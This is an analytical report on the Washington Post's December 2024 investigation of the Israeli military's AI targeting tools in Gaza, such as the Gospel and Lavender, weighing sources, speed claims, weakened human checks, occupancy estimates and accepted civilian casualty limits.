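# The Washington Post's December 2024 investigation of the Israeli military's "AI factory"

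## What the Post reported and how the targeting system worked

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF), Israel's military, use software to search intelligence data and propose targets for bombing. Much of this software comes from Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, which intercepts and analyses communications. The best known of these programs is the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which combines the output of many algorithms to recommend targets. Another, Lavender, scores how likely a person in Gaza is to belong to a militant group. Both drew wide attention during the war in Gaza that followed when Hamas, the militant group that ruled the territory, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023.

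In *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, published in The Washington Post on 29 December, Elizabeth Dwoskin (2024) traced how the IDF had spent about ten years putting AI tools at the centre of its intelligence work. The article opens with the target bank, a list of approved targets and their precise locations that the IDF keeps ready for strikes. Two people familiar with the operation said that heavy bombing ran the bank down, and that the IDF used the Gospel to refill it and keep up the pace of the bombing.

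The Post's larger finding was that senior officers had argued since well before October 2023 about the quality of machine-derived intelligence, whether anyone checked it properly, and whether enthusiasm for it had weakened the IDF's other intelligence work. Some of the Post's sources also said the IDF loosened human checks once the war began, and two former senior commanders partly blamed the focus on AI for the IDF being caught by surprise on 7 October. The IDF denied that its use of AI endangers lives and said the tools had made targeting more accurate.

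### Where the findings come from

Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained documents. Many of the people spoke anonymously; one intelligence officer did so because Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval. The article gives the number of sources for most claims: five for the legal review of targets, three for the way Lavender scores people, and one for some of the wartime episodes. These counts are useful, but a reader cannot tell whether the two people behind one claim are the same two behind the next. The article also doesn't tie particular findings to the documents, and even its account of the internal audits relies on descriptions from former senior officers.

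The named sources mostly knew the programs from outside or from earlier service. Tal Mimran is a former IDF legal adviser. Ben Caspit, a columnist, is writing a book about Unit 8200. Blaise Misztal works for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), which promotes military cooperation between Israel and the United States. The IDF briefed him on its AI in 2021.

Ynetnews' summary of the investigation, *'Man replaced by machine'*, says that Unit 8200 has tried to recruit more Arabic-speaking analysts since 7 October. The syndicated version in the NZ Herald lacks at least this passage.

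The Post mostly added an inside view of the military, reporting disputes among commanders, audits that found faults in software for processing Arabic, and a tool named Flow, which lets soldiers query several datasets and which no outlet had reported before. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) had already revealed the Lavender program in April 2024, based on the accounts of six intelligence officers. It was published by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. The IDF itself had publicized the Gospel even earlier. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, noted that posts on the military's website mentioned an innovation award for the program in 2020.

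Much of the technical detail had also been published three years earlier. In JINSA's *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), retired American officers who had travelled to Israel and met senior officials described the sensors on drones and F-35 aircraft, the underground seismic monitors, the billions of pieces of intelligence and the single database. The Post's account is close to theirs, but the agreement is weaker support than it would be if the two were independent, because Misztal contributed to the JINSA assessment and is one of Dwoskin's named sources. Where the accounts overlap, both may partly be repeating what the IDF told visitors in 2021.

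### How the IDF built the system

Dwoskin's history begins with the IDF's communication failures during its 2006 war in Lebanon against the militant group Hezbollah. Caspit told the Post that intelligence units at the time did not usually share what they knew with soldiers on the battlefield. To end that separation, Unit 8200 and the Mossad, Israel's spy agency, built "the pool", a shared database where Israeli intelligence agencies store what they collect. The sharing took years to achieve. According to JINSA, in the run-up to the May 2021 war, Military Intelligence was still moving data from older systems to a new cloud platform, rewriting its classification rules and disbanding units that resisted or performed badly.

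Unit 8200 was very good at collecting messages, emails and call logs but less good at making sense of them. Its engineers tried off-the-shelf tools that could translate and analyse Arabic and Farsi. Five former military leaders told the Post that these experiments with data science had been going on for more than seven years by February 2021, so they began in about 2013. The unit's leaders debated whether to hire a firm such as Palantir, an American data-mining company, or write their own software, and chose to write their own. The Nation (2024), however, listed software such as Palantir's among the tools that help the IDF select targets. Both accounts can be true if the IDF wrote its main programs and bought others, but Palantir does not disclose operational details, so this remains unresolved.

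The IDF made this effort because it was short of targets. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the IDF set up a targeting directorate of several hundred soldiers and analysts to build up a bank of targets before any war began.

Yossi Sariel, the officer most closely identified with the change, formally took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021, after a sabbatical in Washington and a book on combining human and machine intelligence. Dwoskin presents him as the champion of the Gospel, though the Gospel won its award and the IDF developed Lavender in 2020, before he formally took over. In 2021, a senior intelligence official credited the IDF's first use of machine learning to the head of Military Intelligence and to Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff who had appointed Sariel, according to Ynetnews' *How data and AI drove the IDF operation in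 Gaza*. The change seems to have been something the army's leadership wanted and Sariel sped up, more than one commander's scheme.

Sariel pushed through a reorganisation that split the intelligence work into divisions, which commanders called "AI factories", at a new targets centre at the Nevatim airbase in southern Israel. Each division designed hundreds of algorithms for particular purposes and shared the predictions along the chain of command. The IDF also built apps for troops in the field. Hunter gave them direct access to intelligence, Z-Tube showed live video of an area they were about to enter, and Map It estimated possible civilian casualties in areas that the IDF had told people to leave. A former military leader also used the term, but as a criticism of Unit 8200 as a whole, telling the Post, "This was an AI factory." The former leader complained that machines had replaced people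 in the unit, which had once prized the reasoning of individual analysts and had since filled up with engineers.

The IDF first used the software in war in May 2021. (The syndicated article gives June, but JINSA recorded that Hamas opened fire on 10 May and the fighting lasted 11 days.) Reports differ on how much the software contributed. The Post, citing a talk at Tel Aviv University by a Unit 8200 commander, reported that the IDF used data science to hit 450 targets. The Jerusalem Post and Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* both give 200 new targets, in reports of a talk there by the head of the unit's AI centre, whom they name only as Colonel Yoav. Brumfiel also gives about 200, out of 1,500 that the IDF struck. The larger number may include targets that analysts already knew about and the software only helped to locate,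 but none of the reports gives a breakdown.

### One target, from sensor to strike

Suppose Hamas has buried a rocket launcher in a field. The Israeli military has years of satellite photographs of that field, along with readings from drones, F-35s and seismic monitors. Unit 8200 may also have intercepted a call in which somebody nearby mentioned the launcher. All of this goes into the pool, where software can match it with phone numbers, social media profiles, known contacts and chat groups.

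Separate algorithms then make narrow predictions. One image-recognition program searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that militants used to hide the digging over a buried rocket. Image recognition also picked out tiny changes in the ground from one year's pictures to the next. A former military officer who worked on the systems told the Post that a week's work now took 30 minutes. That is one person's estimate of the time saved, and it doesn't show how many of the suspicious patches had a rocket underneath. JINSA had reported in 2021 that the IDF kept no records of possible targets that analysts examined and rejected, so its engineers had plenty of examples of targets to train on but lacked examples of things that only looked like targets.

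The Gospel collects these programs' estimates. An analyst who queries it gets coordinates and a suggestion that something there may be worth attacking. Mimran told Brumfiel that the program imitates what a group of intelligence officers used to do. The IDF (2024), in an explanation last updated in October 2026, describes a more modest role, in which the Gospel points analysts towards physical objects with a possible military connection. Accounts differ on whether it also identifies people as targets. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, repeated the IDF's position that it does not in Articles of War's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). But Mimran listed individual fighters among its possible recommendations, and in Dwoskin's account Lavender is one of the programs that feed it.

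An analyst then has to test the suggestion. Analysts can open the information behind a prediction, and under the older rule they had to corroborate each finding with intelligence from at least two independent sources and keep updating it, three people told the Post. The sources have to be independent so that one mistake isn't counted twice. For the launcher, an intercepted call and a drone photograph would be enough, but two reports of the same call would not. The IDF relaxed its requirements for Lavender after 7 October, according to some of the investigation's sources.

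If the finding held up, a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it before it entered the target bank, according to five people. John Merriam, a US Army lawyer who studied Israeli targeting with Schmitt in 2015, described the lawyers' part in Articles of War's *Inside IDF Targeting* (2023). They review each proposed target, decide whether it counts as a military objective and point out likely problems of civilian harm. Two legal rules matter most here:

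- **Distinction** requires an attacker to aim only at fighters and military objectives, and never at civilian property or at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive against the military advantage expected.

Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules, but it accepts most of the treaty's targeting rules as binding customary law.

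The launcher now has an entry in the target bank with exact GPS coordinates. For a target in a building, the entry would also specify the floor. An operational commander still has to decide whether to strike, and IDF procedures call for a separate proportionality assessment before each attack. *Beyond the Headlines* (Mimran et al., 2024), published in Articles of War, describes another program for this stage, the Fire Factory, which calculates ammunition, proposes timing and ranks the targets. It also says that a commander may disregard the Gospel's recommendations.

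Ynetnews described one such strike in 2021 from inside an "attack cell", a room where intelligence officers and agents of the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, watched drone video of a Hamas commander's house. They stopped the attack because people were standing under a palm tree nearby. An agent telephoned a neighbour and asked him to move them. Three people stayed, so the cell had an aircraft fire a small missile at the road. The cell bombed the house only after the last of them had scattered. The IDF struck about 1,500 targets in that campaign. By mid-December 2023, a little over two months into the next war, it had struck more than 22,000, according to IDF figures reported by Brumfiel.

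### How a person becomes a target

People enter the system through Lavender, which gives each person a percentage score for the likelihood of belonging to Hamas or to Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group. Three people told the Post that a score could rise if the person was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed addresses and phone numbers, or was named in Hamas files. The first two factors had appeared earlier in Sariel's book as examples of what such a machine could look for, in a passage that +972 cited and Common Dreams repeated. Lavender may follow the book's design, but the book was public, and some of the sources could have been remembering it.

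Colonel Yoav described the method more clearly in his talk, although reports of the talk do not mention Lavender by name. His unit started from people it had already identified as militants, worked out their close circle of contacts, calculated relevant features, ranked the results and set a threshold. The Jerusalem Post reported that officers' feedback then improved the algorithm. A score of this kind measures resemblance to known militants. People who move house often because of bombing or poverty resemble militants in that respect, and more of them score above the threshold when officers lower it.

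The IDF describes Lavender differently, as a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says that analysts may not treat a person's presence in the database as sufficient proof of membership, and it does not mention a score. Schmitt, who had no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses the program, wrote in Articles of War that it has no predictive function, meaning that it does not anticipate who might join a group later. That is different from estimating who belongs to one now. A database can hold scores, so the two descriptions may be of the same program.

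Under either description, the law requires the analyst to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The IDF accepts this rule as binding, as Merriam noted in Articles of War. Neither the IDF's explanation nor Dwoskin's article gives a score at which analysts were supposed to stop treating a person's status as doubtful.

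## The case made by the IDF and its supporters

Yossi Sariel's book *The Human-Machine Team*, published in English in 2021 under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S., argued for much of what Unit 8200 later built. A professor at the National Defense University, the Pentagon-funded institution where Sariel spent his sabbatical, told Dwoskin that the two shared a radical vision of AI on the battlefield and thought Israel should move ahead of its more cautious American allies.

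Sariel argued that an army needs thousands of potential targets during intense fighting, and that relying on people slows the work. In a passage that Abraham quoted, he described a "human bottleneck" both in locating new targets and in deciding to approve them. He argued that a machine that could process enough data would speed up both steps.

Sariel thought algorithms could use people's digital traces, such as phone locations, social media posts, drone footage and intercepted messages, to predict attacks by people acting alone. Armies could use the same data to fill target banks with the names, locations and behaviour of thousands of suspects. He concluded that within five years the technology could replace 80% of the intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages. Dwoskin's account gives no basis for that figure. Those five years have passed, and Unit 8200 has been trying to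 recruit more Arabic speakers since 7 October.

In his book, Sariel counted human approval as part of the delay, whereas the IDF publicly presents it as the main safeguard. Software can speed up approval and still leave the decision to a person, for instance by putting the relevant intelligence on one screen. But an officer who approves targets faster may also spend less time doubting them.

### Speed as a way to save lives

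Ynetnews' November 2023 article *Seek and destroy* describes the kind of case that makes speed attractive. A Hamas squad was preparing to fire an anti-tank missile at Israeli soldiers when a sensor detected it. Within six minutes, the target centre had gathered more intelligence and a jet had bombed the squad. The soldiers were unhurt. Ynetnews did not explain what part software played in those six minutes.

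Blaise Misztal of JINSA told Dwoskin that the faster Israel can find and remove its enemies' capabilities, the shorter the war will be and the fewer people will die. He added that Israel is a small country facing determined enemies and that "technological superiority is what keeps Israel safe."

Misztal's argument depends on what the extra targets are. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023), which drew on a briefing at the target centre, reported that intelligence officers once had the resources to pursue only top-tier targets. With the new system, they could also look for a junior militant using a vague report that placed him near a small "green and orange wall". Killing him probably does much less to end a war than destroying a command post, and the strike may still kill his neighbours. The war had lasted 14 months when The Washington Post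 published its investigation, and there is no way to know whether it would have lasted longer without the software.

Amy Neustein, who edits technical books on speech recognition and AI, argued more forcefully in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (2026) that Israel had little choice. Hamas held more than 240 hostages, Israel's reservists could not stay in uniform for years, and its allies were pressing for a quick end to the campaign. She argued that analysts working by hand could not have produced tens of thousands of precise targets within weeks, so the alternative to Lavender would have been to flatten whole areas with artillery. Neustein offered no evidence that the IDF faced that choice. She also assumes that Lavender produced human targets on that scale, which the IDF denies.

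Tal Mimran, the former IDF legal adviser, is a more cautious supporter. He told Dwoskin that Western militaries must adopt AI to keep up with rivals such as China, but he worried about its accuracy under the pressure of war. "For pace, it's a game-changer," he said, but he did not think the same was true of quality. Part of the reason, he had told Brumfiel a year earlier, is that analysts under pressure are more likely to accept the machine's recommendations, right or wrong, because doing so makes their lives easier. A program with a systematic error can also produce many more bad targets than a person who is wrong.

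### Checking the claims about speed

Aviv Kochavi, the former chief of staff, told Ynet in a June 2023 interview, later quoted by The Jewish Press, that the IDF used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year. In the May 2021 war, he said, the new targeting directorate produced 100 in a day, half of which were attacked. Other people close to the programme described much smaller increases.

| Who made the claim | Before | After | Increase |
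|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi | 50 a year | 100 a day | about 730 times |
| Mimran, to Brumfiel | 50 to 100 in 300 days, by about 20 officers | about 200 in 10 to 12 days | 50 to 120 times |
| IDF briefing, in The Jerusalem Post | 10 in 10 days | about 100 in 10 days | 10 times |

Some of the gap comes from the choice of baseline. Kochavi compared an ordinary year with days of war, when militants reveal themselves by moving and firing rockets. A senior intelligence officer said in November 2023 that an enemy at war behaves differently and "creates new opportunities" (World Israel News, *With 12,000 terrorist positions struck, IDF using AI to locate Gaza targets*, 2023). Kochavi also credited a directorate of several hundred people, so part of the increase he described came from new staff. The briefing's figures may cover Lebanon as well as Gaza, and they count targets that the unit approved,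 whereas Mimran counted suggestions.

Kochavi's rate of 100 new targets a day would have produced 1,100 over the 11-day war in 2021, but the head of Unit 8200's AI centre spoke of 200. Perhaps the directorate reached 100 only on its best days, or the AI centre contributed only part of the directorate's output. A large increase still seems likely because all three accounts describe one, but the figure of 730 is not a reliable measure of what the software added.

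Dwoskin reported that the IDF announced on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza. That is about 460 a day over the 26 days since the Hamas attack, or one every three minutes. Adam Raz, an Israeli historian who interviewed soldiers and commanders, calculated that the IDF hit about two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. At that rate it would have hit 12,000 in just over four days, so his estimate can describe only short peaks.

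Reports differ on what the 12,000 figure refers to. The Guardian, in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reported that the IDF had "identified" that many targets, while World Israel News and Ynetnews reported that it had struck that many. Israeli coverage credited the target centre's officers as well as its software.

The number of new targets among them is even harder to establish. Ynetnews put the directorate's output at about 150 targets a day, which comes to 3,900 by 2 November, about a third of the 12,000. The rest would have to come from the several thousand targets already in the bank and from other units. But a senior intelligence official told The Jerusalem Post on the same day that 90% of the targets hit through the work of AI and intelligence staff were being found and struck in real time. If that applied to all 11,000 strikes in the newspaper's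 report, the daily figure for new targets would be about 380.

The IDF later published its own totals in *Operational Targets* (2024), which gives about 32,000 targets struck from the air in Gaza by 2 April 2024, and a little over 3,600 that the target centre had marked as threats during the war, in addition to those marked earlier. At 150 a day, the centre would have reached 3,600 in 24 days, but the war had by then lasted almost six months. The IDF may have been counting different things as "targets", but none of these publications gives a definition that would reconcile the figures. The strike totals show a very heavy bombardment, but not how many strikes began with a recommendation from the Gospel.

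### The claim that the tools reduce harm

In its statement to the Post, the IDF called claims that its use of AI endangers lives "off the mark". It argued that better compilation of information makes the process more accurate, and that if anything the tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". An intelligence official added that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the data-processing systems and that the Gospel and the other tools do not make decisions autonomously.

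The claim that AI makes targeting more accurate is plausible, because an analyst who can see every relevant intercept and photograph in one place is less likely to miss a report that a family has moved into a building. World Israel News reported that the target centre also used AI to remove old targets from its list, including sites where civilians had appeared or that militants had left.

Software can also help to plan a strike. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, gave an example in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*. A bomb that hits one side of a building may damage the house next door, while the same bomb from another direction may send its blast into open space. A program can compare directions and weapons and find the combination that does the least harm. This makes each strike safer for civilians, but the total harm can still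 rise if other software identifies many more buildings to strike.

The IDF has not supported the claim with figures in any of these statements. A useful test would measure how often its analysts reject the software's suggestions and how often the targets they accept turn out to be wrong, then compare the results with the record of targets that people found unaided. In October 2026 the IDF said that its assessments after strikes had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. Those reviews might include some of this information, but the IDF gave no results from them.

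Military sources also conceded in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* that errors were more likely in rushed operations, such as the rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani in June 2024, when officers had minutes to understand what was happening around a stranded vehicle. The example doesn't involve AI, but it shows that the IDF accepts that speed raises the risk of error, a point missing from its statements about targeting software.

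### How the IDF's account of AI has changed

The IDF was proud of its targeting software before the war. In July 2023, Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* reported, citing officials, that the military used an AI recommendation system to select targets for air strikes. On 2 November 2023 the IDF released a video of exploding buildings, set to dramatic music, and boasted of hundreds of attacks "carried out in an instant". Its text from the same day, translated in Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel’s “Gospel”* (2023), described the Gospel as a way to "produce targets at a fast pace". The program gave an analyst a recommendation, and the goal was for it to match the analyst's own identification completely.

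So the IDF was already describing a human decision at the end of the process. But its stated goal of complete agreement between analysts and software is awkward, because that agreement could come from excellent software or from analysts approving whatever it recommends.

The IDF's tone changed after Abraham's report on Lavender in April 2024. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It wrote that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. This account is difficult to reconcile with the talk in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre had described ranking people by their resemblance to known militants.

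The IDF explained its position at greater length in June 2024, on a page about the Gospel and Lavender. According to the page, analysts may not identify a target based on either program alone. The IDF revised the page on 19 October 2026, so the current wording may differ from what it wrote in 2024. At least one phrase predates the revision, because Dwoskin quoted the requirement that targets meet "the international law definition for a lawful target". The page summarises the binding procedure behind these rules but does not give its text.

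The IDF most recently defended its targeting after the release of *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that premiered in Venice on 10 September 2026. The title is Hebrew military shorthand for collateral damage. In the film, anonymous intelligence personnel describe how the IDF chose targets and how many civilian deaths it accepted. The IDF responded the next day that only people select and approve strikes. On 1 October it issued a detailed rejection, which Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. The IDF stated that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike". It also denied that its directives had ever automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior militant. A military official had suggested that the film's witness confused such permission with a threshold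 above which a more senior commander must approve the strike.

The IDF has been consistent since November 2023 on the central question of who decides, but its description of what the software does has become much more modest. In the 2023 text, it advertised automatic tools for producing targets quickly. The same official told i24NEWS, in *IDF: 'NAZA' documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026), that the military does not use AI to produce lists of targets. Both statements can be true if "target" meant a candidate in 2023 and an approved target in 2026, but the IDF has not explained the difference.

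According to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026), the IDF complained that the film identified no specific targets, dates or locations, cited no directives or records, and relied on junior people who saw only the start of the process. The IDF had not obtained a copy of the film and relied partly on a representative's notes from a screening. Its complaint about junior witnesses is stronger when applied to claims about civilian casualties, because an analyst may remember a high early estimate and never learn that planners later chose a smaller bomb or waited until people had left.

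The official said that all the interviewees had served in the first of seven stages, where analysts gather and cross-check intelligence. That argument is much weaker on AI, because the IDF says its analysts use these tools at that stage. People who worked there were well placed to see how carefully their colleagues checked the results.

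## Whether the targets were accurate and properly checked

Two former senior military leaders told the Post that an internal audit had found that some of Unit 8200's Arabic language software misinterpreted key slang words and phrases. In the text that the NZ Herald syndicated, two people also describe an audit in which a language tool's predictions were less accurate than a human officer's would have been. Both accounts could refer to the same audit and come from the same two people. The Post gives no error rate for the tool or the officer, and the finding applies to language software, not to the Gospel or Lavender as a whole. Even so, this is the only evidence in the investigation that compares a machine with a person doing the same job. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI scientist and outspoken critic of Israel, told the Post that built-in inaccuracies make AI unfit for life-and-death decisions. Human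 analysts also make mistakes, however, and only a comparison can show whether they make fewer than AI does.

The software had trouble with slang. One person familiar with the work said that Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and that the software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. If it flags every mention, analysts have to sort through a mass of useless calls, but if engineers tell it to skip the word, analysts miss the calls about bombs.

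Similar faults turned up during the war. In April 2025 the New York Times interviewed nine Israeli and American officials about the IDF's newer AI tools, including an Arabic chatbot that Unit 8200 had built. According to Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, which summarised the report, much of the available training text was in formal Arabic rather than the dialects people speak. The chatbot missed some modern slang and sometimes returned pictures of pipes instead of weapons, so officers who specialised in dialects had to correct it. The tools also made research much faster.

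Commanders can allow for a tool's weaknesses if they know which findings came from it. But one former senior military official told the Post that reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. Another said that "everything was treated as the same" and doubted that even the people preparing the reports knew the difference.

An officer's approval of a target is a weaker safeguard if the officer doesn't know what kind of evidence is behind it. Suppose a report puts a Hamas commander in a particular house. If an informant saw him go in, the officer should ask how reliable the informant has been and how long ago this happened. If an algorithm matched his phone to the address, the officer should ask whether the commander still carries that phone and how often such matches are wrong. An officer who doesn't know where the report came from can't ask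 these questions, or tell whether two matching reports are separate evidence or the same intercepted call, passed on once by an analyst and once by software.

### How the checks changed after 7 October

Two people told the Post that at the start of the war, the IDF cut the corroboration required for a Lavender prediction from two pieces of human-derived intelligence to one. An intelligence officer said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This person thought halving the work was acceptable in a war, but said the problem was that "they sometimes cut all the work."

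Checking a target's sex can catch some errors, such as a phone that a militant has handed to his wife, but it does nothing to show that a man belongs to Hamas. About half of people picked at random would pass the check, because about half of any population is male.

About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war, and they took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation. The Post doesn't say how many sources gave that range or what the average was, so most of the vetting could have been careful, with a few rushed cases, or the reverse.

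The intelligence officer also described a check that worked better. The IDF obtained real-time photos of people in their homes, and facial recognition software compared the photos with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that these men were still active in Hamas. The April 2025 report was less favourable to facial recognition. According to Ynet, cameras at crossings inside Gaza struggled with covered faces, and soldiers arrested and questioned Palestinians whom the system had wrongly identified as suspects.

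The six intelligence officers in Abraham's report on Lavender described even looser checks. In the first weeks, they said, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence. One spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure that it was a man. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and the officers knew that roughly 10% of its results were errors. Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026) attributes that error rate to the army's own internal check and gives the resulting estimate of about 3,700 people wrongly marked. The IDF did not bomb everyone on the list.

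The 20-second figure is in dispute. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of how people respond to AI advice, says in a footnote that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and cites Dwoskin. Her article is weak support for this because, although the shortest vetting time it gives is three minutes, it also includes the claim that soldiers sometimes skipped corroboration altogether. The 20-second and three-minute figures may also describe different jobs, with one person researching a target and another authorising the strike. The male-only check is more credible because both the Post and Abraham reported it, but both relied on anonymous sources and may have spoken to the same person.

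The New York Times used many more sources for its December 2024 investigation. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) was based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. GDN Online noted that more than 25 of them had helped to select targets. The investigation found that the IDF had adopted flawed methods for finding targets and estimating the risk to civilians. The IDF replied that it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently followed the law, according to The Forward.

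### Estimating how many people were in a building

Even when the target is a real militant, a commander needs to know who else is in the building to judge proportionality. Two people told the Post that software made these estimates by combining drone footage with counts of phones connecting to cell towers. One soldier described a cruder method, which his unit received orders to use for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It amounted to one division:

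*estimated occupancy = phones connecting to a nearby tower ÷ people who normally live in the district*

A result of 25% or less turned a traffic light green, and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The soldier was stunned by how simple this was. The calculation did not account for phones that were off or out of power, or for children who had no phone.

Some invented numbers show how large the error could be. Suppose a district has 10,000 residents and the tower picks up 2,000 phones. The formula gives 20%, which is green. But suppose 40% of the people still there have no phone, and a fifth of the phones are off. Then only 60% of people have a phone and 80% of those phones are visible, so the tower detects 48 phones for every 100 people:

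*2,000 ÷ (0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 4,170 people, or 42% of residents*

The light should not have been green. For a building with 60 residents, the first estimate would put 12 people inside and the second would put 25.

Even a correct figure for the district would not show how many people are in a particular building. Families who flee their homes often crowd in with relatives, so a district average of 20% can include one block that is empty and another that holds twice its usual number of people.

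The New York Times independently described the same weakness. According to Country News, the Times found that the military often relied on a "crude statistical model" based mainly on phone usage, not on extensive surveillance of a single building. This makes the soldier's account more believable, although the 25% threshold and the 50 buildings still come from him alone. The formula also involves very little AI. The soldier said that without AI the military might have phoned people to check whether they were home, which would have been more accurate but much slower.

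The Jerusalem Post made the fair point, in the IDF's defence, that armies estimate collateral damage to limit it. Even in Abraham's report, one source said that a strike was still subject to such an estimate after Lavender had marked the target, and the IDF called off some attacks on suspected junior militants. But a limit on civilian deaths works only if the estimate is roughly right.

### How many civilian deaths commanders accepted

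The limits rose sharply. Mimran gave the Post a figure for the 2014 war in Gaza, and Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation, gave one for this war, citing many soldiers' testimonies. The New York Times' figures below come from the summaries in Israel Hayom (2024) and Country News.

| Whose figure | Period | Type of target | Civilians a strike could put at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
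| Mimran | 2014 | high-level militant | 1 |
| New York Times | earlier campaigns | not specified | 0 to 5 |
| Breaking the Silence | this war | low-level militant | about 15 |
| New York Times | from 7 October 2023 | low-level militant | up to 20 |
| New York Times | from November 2023 | low-level militant | half the earlier limit |
| New York Times | a few strikes in this war | Hamas leaders | 100 or more |

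Mimran's figure is for a senior militant, so comparing it with 15 or 20 for a junior one understates the change, if anything. GDN Online reported that the 7 October order also let officers attack rank-and-file fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, whereas before they had to wait until the fighters were alone outside. The military also dropped its daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger.

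A witness in the documentary *NAZA* recalled that 20 expected civilian deaths "became a benchmark", according to The National (2026). The IDF denies that any such number was automatic permission to strike. In any case, 20 was a ceiling, and most strikes killed far fewer people. Twenty deaths at each of the roughly 32,000 targets the IDF had struck from the air by April 2024 would total 640,000.

### Whether AI raised the death toll

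The Post gave a death toll of 45,000 in December 2024. *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000, officials say* (Shurafa and Magdy, 2026) reported that the count kept by Gaza's Health Ministry had passed 73,000 by June 2026. The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters. *Israel broadly accepts Gaza ministry death toll* (Camino Gonzalez, 2026) noted that the ministry also leaves out the missing and people who died of illnesses related to the war.

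Israel disputed these figures for most of the war. Reuters (2026) reported in January that Israeli media, citing unnamed senior military officials, said the military now accepted that around 70,000 Palestinians had been killed. An IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly denied this on 30 January, according to The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* (2026).

The number of civilians among the dead is much less certain. All Israel News' *Gaza death toll* gave an Israeli estimate of around 25,000 Hamas members killed, which would mean that about 64% of the 70,000 dead were civilians. But +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported that a classified Israeli database listed only about 8,900 militants killed by May 2025. Later fighting is very unlikely to explain the difference, because about nine in ten of the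 people added to the toll after that May would have to be militants. The database may omit militants whose deaths the IDF could not confirm, or the 25,000 may include people the IDF only assumed were militants.

*Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay by Ben Daniel (30 November 2026), makes the fullest case that AI raised the toll. It opens with a cabinet exchange first published by the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About 48 hours into the war, Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, told ministers that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings.

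Ben Daniel argues that AI closed this gap. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. He adds that software divided a mass bombardment into thousands of separate decisions, each of which a lawyer could approve. Halevi's answer supports him, since it shows that a shortage of approved targets was limiting the army's attacks.

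But Netanyahu's reply suggests that the bombing might have been heavy even without AI. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, which cites 15 officers from Military Intelligence and the Shin Bet, found that the IDF sometimes bombarded residential areas when it did not know exactly where Hamas commanders were hiding underground. The pace of the strikes also complicates Ben Daniel's argument. Halevi's 1,500 targets in two days come to 750 a day, while the next 33 days averaged about 410. If both figures count the same thing, the army bombed fastest at the start, when it could draw on the target bank built before the war. Software probably did more to keep the bombing going than to speed it up, which is also how two people described the Gospel's role to the Post.

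No one can neatly divide the deaths between the software and the commanders' decisions, because their effects multiply. In an invented example, an army finds 100 targets and each strike kills two civilians, for 200 deaths. If software triples the number of targets, or commanders instead accept three times as many deaths per strike, 600 civilians die. With both changes the total is 1,800, and 800 of those deaths happen only because the changes were combined. Similarly, Lavender's long list of junior militants and the permission to strike them at home each made the other matter more.

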